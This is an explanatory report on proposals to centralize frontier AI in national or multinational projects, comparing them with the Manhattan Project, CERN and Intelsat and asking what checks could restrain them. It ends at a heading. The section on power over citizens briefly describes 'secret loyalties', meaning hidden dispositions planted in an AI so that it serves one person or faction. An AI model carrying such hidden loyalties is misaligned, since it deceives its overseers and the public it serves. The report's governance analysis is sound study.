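# National and multinational projects to build frontier AI, and how their advocates would check their power

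## What it means to centralize frontier AI, and what counts as a check

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of them, in competition with one another. Centralizing frontier AI would mean moving most or all of that work into one organization answerable to one or more governments. Such proposals borrow their names from older institutions: the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program that built the atomic bomb; CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva run jointly by a group of mostly European states; and Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network. Advocates hope that a single project could protect the technology better from theft and take more time over safety, because it would have fewer rivals. Critics fear the people in charge of it, and most of the argument is about whether anything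 could restrain them.

### The technology and its builders

A general-purpose model learns patterns from very large amounts of text, images and other data, and can then write, translate or program without a separate design for each task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the model processes billions or trillions of examples during training, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections. These strengths, called the model weights, are stored as a very large file of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, and nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them.

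Compute is the computing power, in chips and data centers, used to train and run models. According to the same report, the main stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The chips come from very few suppliers. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between one and three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states. Nearly every plan to govern AI starts from compute because it has so few suppliers and because officials can count chips and find data centers, whereas they often learn what a model can do only after training.

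Belfield defines frontier AI by size, as the models trained with the most compute so far that may also threaten national security. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, defines it by performance. The two definitions cover the same models only as long as more training compute reliably produces more capable models. Belfield concedes that better algorithms would weaken the case for controls based on training compute, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to refinements after the main training stage and to extra compute at the time of use. A ban on large training runs could therefore miss the most capable model in the world.

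Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all cognitive work, though definitions differ. Luong quotes the commission's 2024 definition, under which AGI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, defines it as a system that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. The definition matters because some proposals attach legal consequences to the arrival of AGI. Forethought's draft treaty would have an expert committee decide, if necessary, whether AGI has arrived. Superintelligence is a further stage, at which AI is far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field.

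In late 2026 a few US companies lead frontier AI. Several others, including xAI, Meta and Amazon, also train large models, but Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the contest at the very top as largely among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their challengers are mostly Chinese and mostly publish their models' weights. On December 3, 2026, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a common index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before.

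Other measurements give a longer gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. The US government's testing center, CAISI, judged in April that one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, trailed by about eight months. These comparisons use different tests and models, and all of them leave out whatever the leading companies have built but not released. Still, a US project that absorbed all three leaders tomorrow would start with a lead of months over its competitors' public models. It would also have many Chinese rivals to watch or bargain with, since Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models.

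### Overseeing many developers and concentrating development in one

Debates about "government control of AI" often confuse overseeing developers with concentrating development. A government oversees developers when it tests their models, licenses them or requires reports, but leaves them to build frontier AI. It concentrates development when it moves that work into one project.

Belfield's account of oversight shows how far it can go without turning into concentration. Companies would start with duties to

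- notify the government before a frontier training run,
- describe how they protect the weights from theft,
- report large data centers and large computing jobs for foreign customers,
- share the results of safety tests.

Each duty could become stricter over time. Companies that must give notice of a training run could later need permission for it, as with a rocket launch, and those that must share test results could later need a regulator's approval before releasing a model to the public. A government could enforce all this by letting only compliant companies accumulate advanced chips. With all these rules in place, the state would know about every large run and could refuse any of them, but several companies would still own their models and compete to sell them.

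The United States tried a mild version of this in 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report their plans and safety tests for models above 10^26 training operations. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the order did not require companies to run any particular test, and the next administration reversed it in January 2025.

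Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls licensing and safety standards well-intentioned in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, but regards them as beside the point. He expects the national security state to step in and some form of government AGI project to exist by 2027 or 2028. Belfield treats oversight and concentration as compatible. The paper that lays out the reporting duties also proposes a joint frontier project between the United States and its allies, which would later absorb the remaining projects. A licensing office can also concentrate development if it grants only one license, whatever the arrangement is called in law. A scheme is therefore better classified by how many organizations may train a frontier model once it is running than by its name.

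### Four features that sort the proposals

Any proposal for a centralized project determines, explicitly or by default, who owns the project, who makes its decisions, whether others may compete with it, and who may use what it builds.

The people who own an AI project do not always make its decisions. A company can keep its shareholders while officials tell it what to train, and an investor can own part of a project without a vote. Exclusivity, a rule that forbids frontier training outside the project, matters most to the people left outside. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that a successful national project would probably have to prevent unauthorized development elsewhere, by absorbing friendly projects and blocking hostile ones. A public laboratory that trained large models alongside the companies would centralize less, since it would only add a state-backed competitor.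 Competing companies provide access to their best products without being told to, because each loses customers if it holds them back, while a project with no competitors can withhold whatever it likes.

Two designs answer the four questions differently. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralization is a good idea, but works out how to make it safer if the US government takes direct control of AGI development. Forethought proposes a coalition of democracies modeled on Intelsat.

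| | US government project (Hastings-Woodhouse) | "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought) |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Open. Companies could stay private and work under compulsory contracts | Member states, companies and other investors; the US holds 52% |
| Who decides? | The US executive branch, with a board that Congress would empower | Member states, with votes in proportion to their equity |
| May others compete? | Possibly not, if the government takes the chips that rivals would need | No. Members ban frontier training outside the project |
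| Who may use it? | Whoever the US government allows; the aim is to reach AGI before adversaries | Members, and non-members that give up frontier training, which get cheap but restricted access |

Both projects could end as monopolies, by different legal routes. Members of Forethought's proposed coalition would sign a treaty, while the American project might not need an explicit ban. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel contracts for national defense and direct the supply of scarce materials, to take up so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the law stretches that far without Congress or the courts is contested. In the coalition, the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to win any decision that needs a simple majority. Other members could block it only on major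 questions, such as releasing weights. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this as deliberate, because the United States might join a project that it controls day to day.

### Power over the technology, over citizens and over other states

"Too much power" can mean several things, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about another.

The managers of any centralized project would choose which abilities to develop, when to pause, and what the AI obeys. Developers write a specification of how a model should behave and whose instructions it should follow, then train the model toward it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that, if this training works, the project's governing board would by default have the final say over the content of the specification and how to interpret it where it is unclear. If companies were competing instead,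 people would at least be able to compare a slanted specification with the others.

A project could also hold power over its own country's citizens. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes this danger as the risk of a coup. A single project could more easily keep the most advanced systems to itself. It could more easily build in what Forethought calls secret loyalties, hidden dispositions in an AI to serve one person or faction, because fewer outsiders would have the expertise to discover them. The project would probably also be closer to the head of government, because a president has limited attention and could give one project more of it than each of five companies.

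The most speculative of the three worries is power over other states. Forethought argues that the first project to reach AGI could become a de facto world government. This would require an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI and progress accelerates sharply, and a project that can make its systems do what it wants. The present lead is a few months, so progress would have to speed up enough to turn that lead into a gap rivals could not close. Even then, voters and judges in the host state, where the project has its data centers and staff, might protect their compatriots. But foreigners would have no vote there and little standing in court, so a purely national project with excellent domestic safeguards could leave the rest of the world without any.

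### What counts as a check

A check is a person, body or technical device that can see what a project does and can stop it. Many arrangements called checks can do only one of these, so it helps to ask the same questions about each. Who can see what the project does? Who can say no? Can they enforce that decision? Do they stay independent of the person who runs the project?

Suppose a sports club's auditor reads the bank statements every spring, and one year notices that the treasurer has been paying a relative's firm for repairs that nobody carried out. The auditor can tell the members, but the money has already gone. If the club required the auditor's signature on every payment, the auditor could refuse to sign, but this would help only if the bank rejected payments without that signature. And if the treasurer picks the auditor, the treasurer will not reappoint one who objects.

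Hastings-Woodhouse's design for the American project carefully separates monitoring from the power to refuse. An internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team would watch and report, and technical staff would have a protected channel for dissent. A board of technical experts would approve or reject the training of new models, and Congress would write that authority into law to make the board's refusals binding. The design's weak point is the board's independence, because the board is part of the project's leadership, alongside officials from the executive branch. Much would depend on who appoints its members and who can dismiss them.

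Forethought proposes enforcement through hardware. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. Foreign governments are about as independent of an American project director as anyone could be, but a minister in The Hague with a kill switch would still have to learn in time that there was a reason to use it, and half of the data centers would be in the United States, where American guards would control access.

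Competition can provide some of the same checks without anyone designing it to. Rival companies have the expertise to spot malpractice and a motive to expose it, although they cannot veto anything. Forethought's researchers, who lean tentatively against centralizing, argue that a single project could replace part of this with written rules, but that these would be policy choices and easier to reverse than the pressure on companies to survive competition. They ask what would concretely stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had huge amounts of power. The people who could stop it are probably those it still depends on. A legislature could withhold money, and a supplier could withhold new chips, for as long as the project needed them. Employees could walk out, but this would work only while the project could not run without them, and the AGI it is trying to build could do their jobs.

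## The institutions the proposals copy: the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat

The Manhattan Project depended on Congress for its money, on private companies for its factories and on about half a million workers. Any of these groups could in theory have held it up, but hardly anyone in them knew what it was making.

### The Manhattan Project

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 under General Leslie Groves, and private contractors built and operated most of the plants. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time. Almost two-thirds went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where factories enriched uranium, and about a fifth to Hanford, Washington, where reactors made plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for only 4 percent.

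The workforce was just as lopsided. Using a once-secret personnel report, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts peak employment at 125,310 in mid-1944, with at most a couple of thousand people at Los Alamos and its sister sites. Turnover was so high that the project needed about 485,000 people in all by August 1945, or one American in 250. Workers were free to leave, and many did because of illness or bad housing. But many learned what they had been working on only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, so they could not have left in protest.

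Congress had the strongest veto because it could refuse to fund the project. At first, officials drew on money that Congress had approved for the Army Corps of Engineers, but by 1944 they needed far more. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson describes how officials secretly briefed seven or eight legislators and asked them to hide the money and discourage questions. An army spending bill then included $800 million under the heading "expediting production". One senator got a phone call an hour before his briefing telling him not to let even his own staff know where he was going.

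Members outside that circle were told very little. In February 1945 the under secretary of war, Patterson (1945), described his meeting with a House subcommittee in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*. He had told its members that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, then declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee did not object, but Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the appropriations committee, did, and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him for the time being. Engel eventually visited Oak Ridge, but only after the president personally approved the trip.

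As a senator, Harry Truman led an inquiry into waste in the war effort, and his committee wanted to inspect Hanford. The War Department refused, and according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman became vice president in January 1945 but learned what the project was only after Roosevelt died in April and he became president.

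Congress could have said no to the project and enforced its decision, but the only members who could see the project were the few the executive had chosen to tell. The others would have had to refuse the army money in wartime because of a rumor. This arrangement helped the people running the project. Groves knew the money would come as long as the White House backed him, so he could give nearly all his attention to the bomb. The project went from plans on paper to a successful test in under three years. Some of the speed that makes people want a Manhattan Project for AI came from the absence of oversight.

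The decision to use the bomb belonged to the president. On July 25, 1945, nine days after the test, Truman (1945) wrote in his journal that he had told Stimson to use it against Japan before August 10 and to aim at military objectives, but the two bombs destroyed two cities. The army's written order, also dated July 25, let commanders drop more bombs as soon as they were ready, and Truman did not require his express permission for further bombs until after Nagasaki. Seventy scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had signed a petition asking him to offer Japan public terms first, but it went up through Groves and did not reach Truman before the bombs fell. If a project promises its staff a protected channel for dissent, that channel would need to bypass the director.

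### Britain's veto

One foreign government, Britain's, held a formal veto over the bomb's use. British scientists had done important early work on the bomb, and Britain and the United States agreed to pool their efforts. The *Quebec Agreement*, which Roosevelt and Churchill signed on August 19, 1943, committed each country never to use the weapon against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information about it to a third party without the other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would keep the project under review and allocate scarce materials. In return, Churchill gave up any claim to the project's commercial benefits beyond what the American president thought fair.

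The clause worked as written. Minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1945) for July 4, twelve days before the first test, record that a British field marshal announced that his government agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan. Britain could see what the project was doing, could refuse consent, and did not answer to the American government. But it could not have enforced a refusal, because the plants and the bombs were all in the United States. Since Britain agreed, nobody learned whether the United States would have honored a refusal.

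Britain lost the veto soon after the war, under pressure from Congress. The agreement was secret and no legislature had approved it. When the senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper learned that the United States needed British consent to use its own weapon, they pressed the administration to get rid of the clause. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, reported success to Congress's atomic energy committee. The British negotiators had orders not to ship any of their uranium stockpile, but they gave up most of it, along with the consent clause, after the Americans argued that no Western country would be safe if American bomb production faltered. Lovett was pleased to have eliminated "all embarrassing political provisions".

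In December 1950, Prime Minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington after Truman's remarks at a press conference led newspapers to report that the president was thinking of using the atomic bomb in China. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large* (Jessup, 1950) records that Truman told Attlee he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, and Truman said no, because writing a man's word down did not make it any better. American officials later argued that even the spoken promise should be removed from the British minutes, since the president had corrected it. British governments kept asking for a formal agreement, and *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation* (Jones, 2011) describes American governments as determined to decide alone whether to use the bomb.

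This history is awkward for anyone who hopes that foreign partners and a national legislature will both restrain an American AI project. Congress and the British veto were both checks on the president, but when Congress finally had a say, it pushed to have the veto removed. Legislators answer to their own voters, who may well see a foreign veto as an intrusion. Britain bargained away its veto once it needed American protection more than the United States needed British help.

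### Civilian control and the end of sharing

Congress had meanwhile put the bomb under a public law, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, instead of passing the bill the War Department preferred in 1945. That bill would have given a new commission sweeping powers, which Groves defended as the only way to prevent misuse. According to Atomic Archive, many of the project's scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed it, especially the influence it left to the military and its harsh secrecy rules.

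The Act gave the bomb program to five civilian commissioners. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent, normally for five-year terms that ended in different years, and could dismiss them for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance". The Supreme Court had ruled in 1935 that the same wording barred a president from dismissing an official over a policy disagreement. The commission owned all the country's fissionable material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and almost all the plants that could make it. Private ownership of the material became a crime. The president had to approve bomb production at least once a year. If military officers objected to a decision, they could appeal to the president through the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy.

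The largest change was that Congress gained a legal right to information about the program. During the war, seven or eight legislators had known about it because the War Department told them. Now the commission had to keep a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed". The committee would have nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in either group, as well as its own staff and the power to compel testimony. But Congress made this change a year after Hiroshima, when the race was over and the bomb was no longer secret. Nothing comparable existed while the project was under pressure to finish first.

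The Act did not settle who could order a nuclear attack. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a commentary on the law, notes that it regulates who makes and keeps the weapons but not their use. The president could direct the commission to give weapons to the armed forces, and in 1950 American officials took the view that by law only he could authorize their use. For a few years civilians kept the bombs, and soldiers would have had to ask for them. From Eisenhower's presidency onward the military held nearly all of them.

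The Act also stopped cooperation with the countries that had helped to build the bomb. It banned the exchange of information on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Disclosing secret data with intent to harm the United States could be punished by death. Only treaties and agreements that the Senate or Congress approved after the Act could override it, so a secret pact between two wartime leaders could not. If an American AI project relied on executive agreements with its allies, Congress could override them in the same way.

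### The plan for international ownership

While Congress was writing the Act, the United States was proposing to hand the dangerous part of the technology to an international body. Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, later the first head of the Atomic Energy Commission, sent *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* to Truman in March 1946. It started from the problem that countries that merely promised not to make bombs could still build the same plants for peaceful purposes and convert them later. Inspectors would be little help because, as The Spectator (1946) put it, they "would not always know what to look for".

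The proposed remedy was an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and keep surveying for new deposits. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) lists mining, processing, conversion and enrichment among the work the authority would control. Countries could still do safe work, such as research with small quantities. Any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the authority would be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to guess at intentions. The authority's staff would recognize such plants from running its own. The same reasoning supports giving frontier AI to a single multinational builder and banning it everywhere else.

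On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations. He added punishments and insisted that no country should be able to veto them. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable home from Australia's foreign minister, reports that under Baruch's terms, bomb manufacture would stop and existing bombs would be disposed of only after an adequate system of control was working. Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered by proposing a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as Smith (1946) reported from the American embassy in Moscow.

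Each government had proposed the order of steps that was safe for itself. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to surveys and given up its own program while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could verify that others were not making them. The two governments also could not agree on the veto. On December 30 the UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Moscow would not give up its veto because without it, it would have lost every such vote. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where Gromyko had a veto, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

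Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. The plan's international authority would have had a very clear view of what countries were doing and the right to refuse them anything, but no force of its own. If a great power had defied it, other great powers would have had to threaten war to enforce its decisions.

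### CERN

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding convention in Paris in July 1953, and it came into force in September 1954. The convention bars CERN from any involvement in work for military requirements, the subject that had wrecked the Baruch Plan, and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

A council of the member states governs CERN. Each state sends up to two delegates and has one vote, although contributions are based on national income and the largest members pay many times what the smallest do. The council decides ordinary questions by simple majority. It needs a two-thirds majority to approve budgets and to appoint or dismiss the director-general, and a unanimous vote to admit a new member. Neither the director-general nor the staff may take instructions from any government.

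CERN does very well on the four questions about checks. Any physicist can read its findings, the council can refuse to fund a project, and the director cannot choose the people who sit in judgment. But CERN has never had much power to abuse. It sells almost nothing, its experiments give nobody power over anyone else, and it has no monopoly. The United States built its own accelerators throughout, so CERN never had to stop a rival or decide which countries deserved access. Its two host states, Switzerland and France, could physically take over the site at any time but have had no reason to. We cannot tell from CERN's history whether one vote per state would survive if the laboratory held something that governments badly wanted. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" disagree about how much of the original to keep, and the duty to publish is the hardest part to copy, because nobody can recall published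 weights.

### Intelsat

Intelsat did handle something valuable, and it openly let its strongest member dominate. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces Intelsat's origins to 1962, when Congress created Comsat, a private company, and told it to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Telecommunications carriers had six of the fifteen seats on Comsat's board, members of the public had six, and the president appointed the other three. The United States had the technology to build a system alone, but it wanted partners because it was competing with the Soviet Union for the goodwill of developing countries, and because the likely alternative was a monopoly run by AT&T, which planned a network that would mainly serve rich countries.

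In August 1964 the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. Members contributed capital and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical data. They were supposed to supervise Comsat, which managed the system, but Comsat also represented the United States, the member with the most votes.

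Intelsat allocated votes by members' use of the system, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. They included long domestic calls, such as American calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico, which brought the American share to 60.1 percent. Later members could take no more than 17 percent between them, which guaranteed the United States a majority and therefore a veto. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the agreement of members with another 12.5 percent of the votes. If they had not agreed after 60 days, the threshold fell to 8.5 percent for some of those decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them if those three sided with the United States. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

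The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they did not have the technology. Instead, they got a promise to renegotiate. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Americans took more control early on and accepted that they would have less later. The permanent agreements came into force in February 1973.

| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Permanent agreements, 1973 |
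|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 60.1%, never below 50.5% | At most 40%, however much it used the system |
| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition that lasted until 1979 |
| One vote per country | Nowhere | In a new assembly of member states |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed, through a set procedure |

The rule against separate systems depended on the United States' monopoly on rockets in the West. When France and West Germany wanted the Americans to launch their Symphonie satellite in the early 1970s, the United States agreed only on condition that it carry no commercial traffic, and the Europeans went on to develop their own rocket, Ariane. Regional systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1980s, and fiber-optic cables in the 1990s. With the Cold War over and prices falling, the richer members lost interest, and they privatized Intelsat in 2001.

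Intelsat is the only one of these institutions whose dominant member gave up control on a schedule it had agreed to in advance. The United States did so because its partners were catching up. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to give up control of an AI project if it expects its dominance in AI to grow. A promise to renegotiate in ten years would then be worth little to the weaker members, who would have less to offer by then. But they would start with more to offer than Europe had in 1964. The United States needed no allied technology to build satellites, whereas it now relies on Taiwan's TSMC to make advanced chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines TSMC uses.

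### Where the analogies break

The nuclear comparison is by far the most popular. A congressional advisory commission recommended a Manhattan-style AI program in 2024, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, distrusts such historical parallels because they comfort people. Those who invoke the nuclear arms race, for example, know that it ended without a nuclear war.

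Rebecca Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy is misdirecting AI policy, but finds one part of it useful. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in the online magazine War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) compares the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of AI companies, who individually decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions. Both decisions depend heavily on one person's judgment, but the harms differ. A launch kills within half an hour, while a released model does its damage later, through strangers who misuse it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of release to the public.

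That comparison also counts against moving the decision from the companies to the government. The US government has controlled nuclear weapons for eighty years, under elected presidents and with Congress legally entitled to information, yet one person can still decide to launch them. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, that members of Congress have introduced bills to limit it, and that some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree. The usual defense of the American rule is that a president may have only minutes to respond to an incoming attack. Nobody has to decide in minutes whether to train or release a model, so an AI project could require several signatures with much less risk. Nuclear history suggests that the project would need this requirement from the beginning.

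AI is also much less specialized than anything these institutions made. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 relied on separating dangerous nuclear work from safe work, and CERN relies on separating military research from civilian research. Intelsat could remain civilian because armed forces built separate satellites for secret communications. A frontier model that is good at finding and repairing flaws in software is also good at finding flaws to attack, and the two abilities can't be separated. An unauthorized enrichment plant would have been clear evidence that a country had violated the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, but a large data center running AI could be serving an ordinary business such as a bank.

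Commercial interests also make these institutions harder to copy for AI. When Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material, there was very little private property to take, and the law provided compensation for it. AT&T already had a strong commercial interest in satellites, but the government had developed much of the technology and controlled every rocket. By contrast, private companies own the leading AI models and almost all the advanced chips, and their customers use the models every day. Forethought puts the AI market at over $600 billion, against about $23 billion for satellite communications. A government that wanted a monopoly would therefore have to buy out, compel or close a working industry, and then decide who should get the products.

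AI models are much cheaper to copy than bombs, a difference that is easy to overlook. By August 1945 the Manhattan Project had produced four nuclear devices, which Brookings estimates cost an average of $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. Each additional bomb needed more uranium or plutonium, so the Atomic Energy Act could control the arsenal by controlling the material, with the president setting the quantity every year. Nearly all of a model's cost comes before the first copy exists, and after that the only material left to count is the chips that run it. The World Wide Web software, invented by a member of CERN's staff, was both general-purpose and free to copy. CERN put it in the public domain in 1993 and has had no say since in what people do with it.

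## A Manhattan Project for AI in the United States

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to start a Manhattan Project for AI. The twelve-member commission reports every year on how trade with China affects American security. Its recommendations are not binding, but it put this one at the top of a list of 32, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. That gave official standing to an idea that Leopold Aschenbrenner had popularized five months earlier.

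### What the commission asked for

USCC's *Recommendations*, the commission's running list of its proposals, proposes that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defines AGI as systems that would at least match people in every kind of thinking, and would also "usurp the sharpest human minds" at any task. (The commission presumably meant "surpass".) These are different standards, because a system could match ordinary people in every domain well before it beat the best specialist in every field. The recommendation doesn't specify which standard the program would have to meet.

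Congress would give the executive branch broad authority, and money, for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also have the secretary of defense give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of two priority ratings that the government can attach to orders under the Defense Production Act. Suppliers, and their own suppliers, have to fill DX orders before any others. The Pentagon reserves the rating for a few programs, such as ballistic missile submarines.

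The rating would give the AI program priority for chips, transformers and turbines. Other buyers would have to wait, which could shut out rivals without a formal ban, as in the scenario Hastings-Woodhouse describes.

Congress normally votes money a year at a time, which gives legislators a regular occasion to ask questions. Longer contracts make sense here because nobody will build a power plant on a one-year commitment, but a later Congress that changed its mind would have to pay to cancel them.

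The recommendation contains nothing on oversight. It names no agency, director or board, and it requires neither safety tests nor reports to Congress. Elsewhere in the same list, the commissioners did ask for reporting, recommending that the Commerce Department send congressional committees the details of certain export licenses within 30 days of granting them. The AGI recommendation also includes no budget figure, no rule about ownership and no ban on competitors. Taken literally, it proposes a very large program of purchases from existing companies, whereas the original Manhattan Project built its own secret factories.

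### What became of the recommendation

The commission did not publicly repeat the idea a year later. All twelve commissioners approved USCC's *2025 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2025), which has 28 recommendations. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins with a proposal for a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. On AI, the commissioners wanted tracking technology for advanced chips, and wanted Chinese customers to rent access to the most powerful exportable chips through the cloud instead of buying them. The large national effort they proposed this time was in quantum computing, with a national goal to be met by 2030. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) put that proposal in its headline.

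The commission classified the second of its ten key recommendations for 2025, disclosing only that it concerns advanced technology competition between the United States and China. It could have renewed the call for an AGI program or addressed something else.

USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), dated November 18, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to model weights. Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), counts 30 recommendations and mentions no AGI program. Under the AI recommendations it describes, Chinese open-weight models would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited authorization before being used in critical infrastructure, national security work or the handling of sensitive personal data. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale did not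 use up manufacturing capacity the United States needed.

The commission has neither withdrawn its 2024 proposal nor publicly renewed it. It now focuses on denying China chips and keeping Chinese models out of sensitive places. Others in Congress share these concerns. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that no American open-weight alternative competed on both price and performance. A secret program would do little to change this, because it would not produce a cheap model that anyone could download.

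### Aschenbrenner's Project

The commission did not describe how its program would work, but Aschenbrenner (2024) describes how such a project might, partly as a forecast, because he expects events to force the government into one whether or not anyone plans it. In Situational Awareness, the leading labs "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and democracies form a coalition. He leaves the legal form open. It might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or be a joint venture between the government, the labs and the cloud companies. In either case, the few hundred researchers who matter most would move to a secure site.

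The security measures come close to those of a nuclear weapons plant. Data centers would have no connection to outside networks, and guards would protect them like important military bases. Researchers would work in SCIFs, the sealed rooms that agencies use for secret intelligence, and would accept vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to quit. Several people would have to sign off before anyone could run code. The National Security Agency would keep trying to break in, to find weaknesses before anyone else did. Aschenbrenner proposes the multiple signatures as a defense against spies, but of these measures, only the signatures could also restrain the project's own leaders, if the leaders could not exempt themselves.

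Aschenbrenner proposes two circles of allies. The inner one, modeled on the Quebec Agreement, would include Britain, where much of Google DeepMind works, and the Asian allies that matter to chip production. Britain's veto under the Quebec Agreement lasted less than five years. A wider group of countries would get civilian benefits in return for not building the dangerous systems themselves, as under Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program.

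He relies on the American constitutional system to guard against abuse: a chain of command that leads to an elected president, a Congress that controls the money, and courts. Once the emergency had passed, civilian uses would return to private companies, much as they did with nuclear power. He argues mostly that private control would be worse, because a chief executive with superintelligence would answer to a company board at most. He thinks it absurd to leave "random CEOs" in charge of it.

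This argument has some force as a comparison, but the checks it describes are weak. A chain of command restrains everyone except the person at the top. Courts act only when someone with standing sues, and people can rarely sue over a program they don't know about. Congress is the strongest of the three checks, because nobody could hide trillions of dollars in an army spending bill, as officials hid $800 million under a vague heading in 1944. But legislators can approve an enormous sum without learning what the AI obeys. In the 1940s, civilian control came only after the race to build the bomb was over.

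*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared the essay's dated forecasts with what had happened by May 21, 2026. Most of the technical and infrastructure forecasts it examined had come true, had gained support or were on track, but most of the political ones had not. The labs had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars in spending, the democracies had not formed a coalition, and the government had loosened its export controls. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2027 or 2028, so his forecast of a government project could still come true.

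### Gladstone's emphasis on security

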